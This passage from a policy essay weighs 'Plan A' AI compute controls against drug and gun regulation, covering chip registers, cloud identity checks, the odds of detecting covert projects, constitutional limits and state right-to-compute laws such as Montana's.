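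The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see inside data centers if it wants to. The president can also commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. The group argues that the taps would spread power by showing the public and foreign governments what the US government can already see.

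That reply is only partly convincing. A company can challenge a particular order in court, but a permanent tap needs no new order. The medicine comparison supports registering chips and their buyers, but it gives little support for monitoring what the chips compute, because an inspector who counts pills at a factory learns nothing about the people who take them.

### Few makers

Alexander argues that chip factories would be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. The supply figures support his argument, and so does the record of drug-ingredient controls, which worked more often when applied to wholesalers than to retailers.

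Prescription painkillers are a difficult case for this premise. Drug companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012, and three registered manufacturers made about 88 percent of them, according to DEA records that the Washington Post published in 2019. The DEA kept these shipments in a database, but the government did too little with the data while huge numbers of pills reached people who misused or resold them. States and cities later used the same records in lawsuits that ended in settlements worth tens of billions of dollars.

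A supporter of chip rules can reply that suspicious orders are easier to spot for accelerators than for the pills, because large accelerator orders go to far fewer buyers than the many thousands of doctors and pharmacies that handled the pills. But China's chip dealers already get their stock through resale, several steps after Nvidia's own sale. Because there are few chipmakers, it is easy to record where chips go first, but officials still have to read the records and act on them in time, since a lawsuit ten years later would do little to prevent the disaster that Plan A is meant to avert.

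### Home computers

Plan A would leave today's laptops and gaming computers alone, but its critics doubt that this would last. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault describe a family who learn that their home server is too powerful to run without special approval. Both work at the Abundance Institute, which opposes most licensing of AI. They acknowledge that the computing thresholds in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only the largest developers, but they argue that the bill would have made a lower threshold easier to pass later.

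Competition among chip designers could lead officials to extend licensing to slower chips. If a law covers chips above a certain speed, manufacturers will sell chips just below it, and some buyers will train AI on those. Officials will then want to lower the limit. Desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI are often at least a third as fast as its data-center chips, so they would probably be covered next, well before ordinary gaming cards.

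Controls on dual-use goods have both expanded and loosened over time. Federal controls on cold medicine ingredients began with bulk powder and later extended to retail sales, while the government repeatedly relaxed its export limits on computers. Gaming cards are a much poorer substitute for accelerators than the exempt cold medicines were for the controlled ones, so there is less pressure to cover them now. Better algorithms could increase that pressure as the thresholds become outdated.

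The critics' concern has a basis in Plan A, which provides for a tax on consumer hardware if production grows enough. Alexander replies that even then nobody would need a license to buy a laptop, and that the tax might never be necessary. But a tax could have much the same effect as a ban on someone who can barely afford a fast computer.

### Rented chips

People can use an accelerator without owning it, whereas a patient must have a Xanax pill to benefit from it. Renting 1,000 H100s for 12 days, long enough to reach the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would cost about $1.6 million at $5.60 per chip per hour. Buying the same chips would cost about $31 million. A register of owners would list only the cloud company, not the customer who rented the chips.

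Controlling possession therefore controls use only if cloud companies check their customers, much as pharmacies check prescriptions. Researchers and officials have proposed several versions:

- In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed identity checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train frontier models. Smaller customers would have been exempt.
- In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have reported foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.
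- The November 2026 rule on remote access relies on export licenses instead.

Under the first of these, the student who wants the equivalent of eight gaming cards could rent it without any special check. Under the second, she would have to prove her identity only if she were a foreigner.

An identity check shows who pays for the chips, but not what they are used for. A customer could also hide behind a shell company or split the work among providers, as smurfs split their purchases of cold medicine among stores. Splitting a training run doesn't require linking distant data centers. The customer can train a model for a day with one provider, save the partly trained model, and continue the next day with another. If she divided a run of 10^24 operations equally among ten providers, each would handle only 10^23. A shared database like the one for cold medicine would reveal the total, unless she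 used a different name each time.

Cloud companies also have more control after a sale than pharmacies, which can't take back a pill. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses, see whether the machines are linked for training, and cut the customer off in the middle of a job. With good checks, officials could control rented chips better than chips in private buildings.

Better control of rented chips reduces privacy. Barkley and Chinault warn that limits on personal hardware could force people to rely entirely on centralized cloud companies. If the student couldn't buy her cards, she would have to run every experiment for her thesis on a computer whose owner could watch and report her. Alexander points out that people already accept something similar from banks, which know their customers and report suspicious payments. But banks see their customers' payments, not everything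 their customers write.

Many people use a finished model over the internet without renting any particular chip. Seeing what users do can be of little help, as one case at OpenAI shows. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities to the person's posts about gun violence. OpenAI's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible and imminent plan, and did not call the police.

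### How much failure is tolerable

Most people who study gun policy would call a permit law a success if it prevented a fifth of gun homicides, but preventing a fifth of the projects that could each cause human extinction would be close to worthless. Scher and colleagues fear that kind of disaster, so their draft treaty has to meet a much stricter standard than a law on guns or drugs.

Suppose 20 groups each start a secret AI project and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all 20 is

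0.95^20 ≈ 0.36,

so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds. To bring that below 10 percent, inspectors would need to stop each project with a probability of about 99.5 percent. No gun registry or purchase limit has come near that.

Inspectors have more time than a pharmacist, who sees a buyer for a few minutes. A secret project with few chips might need ten years. If inspectors had a 30 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have about a 3 percent chance of staying hidden that long. This calculation is optimistic, because a project that has stayed hidden for three years is probably better hidden than most.

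A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently one of Plan A's authors, estimates that a covert project with about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal would have roughly a 10 percent chance of developing AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The commenter puts the chance that the deal itself collapses or badly degrades by then at about 50 percent.

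On those numbers, a political failure is a bigger risk than a hidden data center. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes how one could happen. Each government would be able to destroy much of the other's computing power, but the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements about which research is too dangerous. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until one gives way. The critique doubts that either country would risk its economy on those terms. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to add, and would welcome a better design. Medicine controls avoid this problem because the United States can enforce them without China's agreement.

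People who think AI will be far less dangerous can accept more leakage, but they also have less reason to accept the rules. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, opposes large sacrifices of property rights without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He adds that safety research has advanced alongside AI's abilities, and he doubts a pause in 2023 would have taught anyone how to make today's models safe.

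*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks expectations about AI explain most of the disagreement. He would side with the critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were sure superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggests both camps agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extreme pandemic. The article objects that nobody could guarantee such a promise would be kept, and that people have already sped past several earlier warning signs.

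### Guns, speech and property

The Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms gives American gun owners a legal protection that chip owners lack. Since the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision in 2022, a government has had to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition. Even so, a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's handgun permit requirement in 2024. A graphics card is not a weapon in the constitutional sense, so opponents of a chip law would have to rely on other rights.

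Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, says that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He cites no cases, but some would support his claim. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. A critic could argue that computing power now serves the same purpose as paper and ink, since people use it to write, make films and publish software.

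The government would reply that a threshold on chips applies to everyone, whatever they compute. Courts usually uphold such a rule if it serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary, so a chip register would probably survive. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models is more vulnerable because a federal appeals court held in 2000, in a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts would have to decide whether that protection extends to the billions of numbers in an AI model.

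Courts might also limit inspections. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed officials to inspect gun dealers without a warrant. In 2015 it refused to allow the same for hotels' guest records, noting that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated enough for such inspections: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. Unless courts added data centers to that list, their owners could insist on a chance to object before handing over records. Inspectors would generally need a warrant to enter a private home, which is another practical reason to keep any licensing threshold well above one accelerator.

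Whether the government must pay owners depends on what it does with their chips. It would owe nothing for requiring them to register. It would have to pay if it seized the chips, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about raisins, that the Constitution protects movable goods from seizure as fully as land. It probably would not have to pay for Plan A's rule that owners need permission to resell chips. In 1979 the court ruled that the government could ban the sale of lawfully acquired eagle feathers without compensating their owners, partly because they could still keep the feathers, as chip owners could keep their chips. The draft treaty's option of moving privately owned chips into monitored buildings is a harder case, because the owners would lose possession but could still use the chips over a network.

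### State "right to compute" laws

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines computational resources broadly enough to include a phone, an algorithm or a data center. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means, and gives examples such as preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

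Montana was the only state with a general law of this kind when Barkley and Chinault surveyed the bills in early 2026. Arizona has a narrower one, which stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | General right to compute | Law since April 2025 |
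| Arizona | Computing at home, against local restrictions only | Law since 2025 |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | Failed in the state House |
| New Hampshire | General right to compute | Did not become law in 2026 |
| Ohio and South Carolina | General right to compute | Introduced, as of early 2026 |

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also mentions a bill in South Dakota. The New Hampshire bill ended in "interim study", according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). More bills may follow, because ALEC, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model *Right to Compute Act* with the same test as Montana's.

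Supporters see these laws as an extension of older freedoms. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argues in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that people can't fully exercise their rights to speak, innovate and own property without a right to use technology. Barkley and Chinault add that governments should punish harmful conduct, such as fraud, and leave computing capacity alone. That approach works when a court can deal with the harm afterward, but it offers little protection against a disaster that would leave nobody to prosecute.

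None of these laws could block Plan A. Montana's act binds only the state and its local governments, and under its own terms it doesn't override federal law. It would matter if Montana tried to license graphics cards itself. If the student lived there, the state would have to show that her eight cards posed a danger serious enough to justify a license and that no milder rule would do. It seems unlikely that the state could show this. A simple register might be allowed, because the act applies to measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of a computer, and a register would let her use her cards as before.

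So far the disputes over Montana's act have been about data centers. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre site in Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval by two-thirds of county voters. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that the county commissioners were unsure whether they could legally regulate the site, and quotes their chair as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

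In October 2026 the city of Missoula broadened its definition of a data center to stop data centers from expanding there, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026). CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, has sued and argues that the ban violates the act, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026). The city can point out that the act lists preventing data center nuisances as a compelling interest, but it would still have to show that a ban was necessary and that a narrower rule, such as a noise limit, would not be enough.
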